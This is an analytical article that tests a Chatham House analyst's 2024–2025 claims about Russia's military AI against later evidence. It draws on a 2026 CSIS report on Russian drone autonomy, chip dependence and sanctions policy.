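The report advised Western governments not to talk of a "capabilities gap" with Russia, in case it emboldened the Kremlin, but also to signal their own dominance, which is hard to do at the same time. More concretely, it proposed tighter sanctions on precision engineering and electronic components. Military AI needs many of the same components, and in 2025 Boulègue found that Russia still depended heavily on suppliers in third countries to replace those it had once bought from the West.

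## His view of Russian military AI since 2022, tested against later evidence

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Boulègue has returned to military AI in Chatham House papers of July 2024 and July 2025, each time in a few paragraphs of a much longer study of Russia's forces or arms industry. He argued that Russia lacked the chips, specialists and money needed for AI, and that its drones were therefore still remotely controlled. Research from 2026 supports his view that Russia depends on foreign chips, but also shows that Russia has put simple AI into cheap drones and launched thousands of them.

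### The 2024 paper

*Assessing Russian plans for military regeneration* (Boulègue, Bronk and colleagues, 2024) examines how quickly Russia could rebuild its forces while still fighting in Ukraine. Boulègue's introduction does not mention AI, but his chapter on the arms industry lists military AI, microchips and military robots among the fields where Russian efforts to innovate fall short.

In the same chapter he qualified his "good enough" judgement, writing that adequate technology would not suffice against an equally advanced opponent in space systems, AI and automation, electronic warfare or hypersonic weapons. He expected Moscow to start fewer high-tech programmes in its next armament plan and to rely more on low-tech warfare. He expected any progress to come in small steps and in a few narrow areas.

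Jaclyn Kerr, a specialist in defence technology at the US National Defense University, wrote the chapter on Russia's asymmetric methods. She mentions AI only briefly, as software that supports tools such as cyberattacks, jamming and drones. Her account of the drone war is more useful here. Russia began the invasion without several important types of drone and was slow to fire artillery at targets its drones had spotted. Volunteers bought Chinese commercial models, and the government bought drones from Iran. By 2023 Russia was using drones extensively and had hundreds of small, mobile jamming units at the front.

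Kerr found that the advantage in drones and jamming had passed back and forth between the two sides, and that the contest had increased interest in automation, which reduces reliance on signals an enemy can jam. She also thought the war seemed to favour large numbers of cheap, expendable weapons that their makers could improve quickly. If so, an industry that struggles to build advanced weapons could still use AI effectively.

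### The argument for innovation stagnation

Boulègue based his 2025 paper mainly on published research and the Russian press. He also drew on his interviews, the online workshop and a private round table with military experts in December 2024. He does not name the speakers at the workshop or the round table, so readers cannot check the few points that rest on what they said.

Boulègue uses "innovation stagnation" to mean that Russian research bodies still produce ideas and blueprints, but the industry struggles to turn them into weapons it can make in quantity. Instead, it adds newer components to proven designs. He calls this "smart adaptation", a phrase he credits to researcher Aleksi Päiväläinen.

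Part of his explanation is financial. The state does not pay for weapons in advance, so manufacturers must borrow to make them. Banks became reluctant to lend after many manufacturers failed to repay earlier loans. The defence ministry also pushes prices down, which leaves firms with little to invest. Rostec controls about 75 per cent of military-industrial companies, and Boulègue argues that its dominance has stifled competition and research.

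The industry is also short of people and machines. Estimates of its labour shortage range from 140,000 to 400,000 workers, and the higher figure is about a fifth of the workforce. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the machine tools in Russia come from abroad. China's share of imported tools rose from 13 per cent to almost 90 per cent in 2023, but Boulègue writes that the Chinese replacements are generally less precise than Western tools. The Western machines Russia already owns are wearing out, and sanctions make spare parts hard to get.

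On research, he points to the Advanced Research Foundation, which started with about $70 million a year for 40 to 50 projects, or less than $2 million each. He also notes that Russia ranked 59th out of 133 countries in the 2024 Global Innovation Index.

These figures are good evidence that the industry is under strain, but some of them are of little use for judging military innovation in 2025. The figure for the foundation's budget comes from his 2018 paper with Connolly. He writes that 70,000 IT specialists have left Russia since 2022, but his source is a Finnish report from 2022, which could cover only the first months of the exodus. The innovation index ranks whole economies, so a country can rank low and still make good drones. His claim that more than a third of Russia's GDP comes from the arms industry is also hard to reconcile with defence spending of 6.3 per cent of GDP.

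Boulègue makes several exceptions for drones. He names them among the few products for which Russia has replaced imports, and among those whose production has coped better with wartime demand. He also says drone making is one of the few fields with lively small and medium-sized technology firms. These exceptions weaken his case on AI, because Russia has used AI most visibly in drones.

### His claims about drones and AI

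Boulègue again praises Russia's progress in drones since 2008, but he argues that it has concentrated on giving its forces more robots and has made much less progress in making them autonomous. He writes that the systems in service are not designed for autonomy and that human operators control them remotely. He adds that Russian discussions of autonomy still assume a human in the loop, partly because autonomous systems need a technological leap that Russia is unlikely to make under current conditions. Further progress would depend on advanced chips, computing power and drone engines, all of which are harder for Russia to get under sanctions.

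Boulègue says the Russian military is putting considerable effort into AI, mainly through the Era technology campus, for use in electronic warfare, robotics, command and control, and cyberwarfare. The Kremlin also values AI as a source of prestige. But the work lacks specialists and chips, and he calls it severely underfunded. The war helps in one respect, by providing operational experience that researchers can use. He discusses AI in the paper only as a Russian military capability and does not address AI safety more generally.

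Several of these claims rest on old sources. For remote control, he cites Bendett's chapter in the 2021 report. For the human in the loop, he cites an April 2020 article in the state news agency RIA Novosti, headlined "Vitaly Davydov: terminators will replace human soldiers". For the lack of money, he cites a 2018 article from the Washington think tank Brookings. He also describes AI as a way of "augmenting and amplifying existing capabilities" and attributes the phrase to Kerr's 2024 chapter, where it does not appear.

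A 2021 description of Russian drones cannot show what Russia was flying in 2025. By then the two sides had spent three years changing their drones in response to each other, as Kerr had described in a paper that Boulègue led. An old source can still be right, and Boulègue does use newer work elsewhere in the passage, including a 2023 text by Konaev.

### What Russian drones could do by 2025

Bondar (2026) provides the most detailed test of his claims in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for CSIS. Bondar used Russian policy documents, official statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to the Western chips inside them, but its specialists do not always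 exaggerate the quality of Russian technology. For example, they were more sceptical about the Lancet than its manufacturer was.

The four drones that Bondar studied most closely differ widely in how much they leave to the operator.

| Drone | What the operator does | What the onboard software does | Cost and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | Flies it remotely | Provides limited automated help | Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot it down |
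| Lancet | Selects the target and probably guides the final approach | Helps recognise targets and refine the drone's aim | About $50,000; roughly 400 launches in September 2025 |
| Molniya | Selects the target and locks on to it | Follows the target and completes the attack if the link fails | From about $300 for the first model; roughly 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 |
| V2U | Probably nothing after launch in the latest versions | Navigates, searches for targets and selects them | No launch figures |

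The Orion fits Boulègue's account well. Its maker, Kronshtadt, was the kind of indebted, state-dependent firm he describes, and it produced much more publicity about AI than usable AI. It relied heavily on state contracts. Since 2021 it had promised increasing autonomy and groups of drones that would divide tasks among themselves, but Bondar found no evidence that such groups had reached the battlefield. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy, with mounting debts and lawsuits from subcontractors.

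The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. One Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last part of an attack. Bondar connects this with IRRA, the software that civilian drones from the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, use to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires. The link rests largely on the similar names. Ukrainian specialists also doubted that the Lancet guided itself in one widely publicised strike on a sea drone, because it seemed to fly as if a person were controlling it.

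If Bondar is right about the software, the Lancet counts against Boulègue's claim that civilian research and the arms industry exchange little. She concludes that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that serve both civilian and military markets, because they have more data and more chances to test their software.

The Molniya drone is harder to reconcile with his view. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages, out of foam, plywood and commercial electronics. The state then paid to expand production. Once the operator has chosen a target, software tracks it through the drone's camera as a moving shape that stands out from its surroundings, but does not classify it as a tank or a lorry. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone can still steer itself into the target. According to Bondar, every version in mass production now has basic AI functions of this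 kind.

A person still decides what the Molniya attacks, so Boulègue's statement about the human in the loop holds for this drone. His statement about remote control does not, because the drone can fly the last part of its attack without an operator. The first reports of Molniyas at the front date from May 2024, more than a year before his paper came out.

The V2U, a small attack drone, appears to have no operator once launched. It has a warhead of up to three kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact American computer for running AI, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those from October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so nobody could have approved or cancelled their attacks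 after launch.

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The missing modems are good evidence that the later V2Us flew without an operator. There is less evidence about how they choose targets. Bondar cites an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group. However, V2Us still had modems a month or two later, so an operator may have been involved. She also infers that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says she cannot confirm this.

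Despite these doubts, the later V2Us contradict Boulègue's claims about both remote control and the human in the loop. He could not have known about them, since they turned up months after his paper. But his description was out of date within months, and it was risky to base it on sources from 2020 and 2021.

### Why dependence on foreign chips did not stop Russia

Bondar strongly confirms that Russian drones depend on foreign parts. In a Ukrainian database of components from captured Russian weapons, she identified 705 drone parts that could support AI. Companies based in the United States made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of the total. China matters more as a route, because many Western chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong. Boulègue had likewise written that Russia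 bought heavily through China while the most advanced components remained Western.

Bondar included every processor that could in theory run AI, so the count does not show how many Russian drones use AI. She notes that having such a chip does not prove that a drone is autonomous.

Boulègue was wrong to conclude from Russia's dependence on these parts that it was unlikely to field autonomous systems. His own research gave him reason to be careful. In the 2024 paper he wrote that Russia could still obtain enough Western military-grade components despite sanctions, and in 2025 he described the smugglers, front companies and intermediaries that supplied them. Sanctions made chips more expensive and deliveries less reliable, but the V2U still contained a Jetson Orin.

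Simple autonomy also needs less technology than his argument implies. The Molniya's tracking software does not have to identify the objects it tracks, so the computing is simple. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images. For larger tasks, Russian developers adapt openly released Western and Chinese models, such as Llama and DeepSeek. This saves Russia much of the cost of training its own and makes the shortage of specialists less of an obstacle.

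Boulègue never defines the "genuine autonomy" that he thought would require a leap. If he meant machines that can understand a battlefield and take over most of a soldier's work, Bondar's report gives no evidence that Russia is close. She describes Russian AI as a set of narrow functions and says Russia is not competing with the leading powers in advanced AI research. If he meant a drone that can find and attack a target without an operator, Russia seems to have built one from commercial parts.

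His broader theory of Russian innovation has held up better than his claims about AI. He expected small improvements to simple or proven weapons, and the camera-based tracker added to the plywood Molniya drone is one. But he underestimated how much such improvements could achieve, and he paid little attention to where they came from. He describes military research as overcentralised, with design bureaus and state institutes doing most of the work. The Molniya began outside that system, and the state adopted it after it had proved effective in combat. Boulègue had left open whether Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, could reform the industry. Belousov has said he is satisfied with garage-level production of drones.

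The war has also helped Russia more than Boulègue's brief remark about operational experience suggests. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubicon, a centre that fights with drones and trains other units to use them. Its instructors work at the front and spread new tactics from one sector to another. Volunteer drone schools let operators try out new equipment and report back to the engineers. Bondar considers training more important to the results than hardware alone.

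The evidence on money is less clear. Under Russia's national AI strategy, companies' yearly investment in AI is meant to rise from 123 billion roubles to 850 billion by 2030, and the number of AI specialists graduating each year from about 3,000 to 15,500. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the new state armament programme make large-scale use of AI, which goes against Boulègue's forecast of fewer high-tech projects. But these are only targets and instructions, and because the armament programme is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much money will follow.

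Boulègue advises Western governments to use sanctions to force Russia to "go cheap" in fields where cheap technology is not good enough, and his 2024 list of such fields included AI. That may work for satellites, which need specialised electronics that are hard to replace. It is much less promising for attack drones, because the Molniya was designed to be cheap and uses ordinary civilian parts that are difficult to restrict. Tighter controls on compact AI computers such as the Jetson could still make drones like the V2U harder to build in large numbers.
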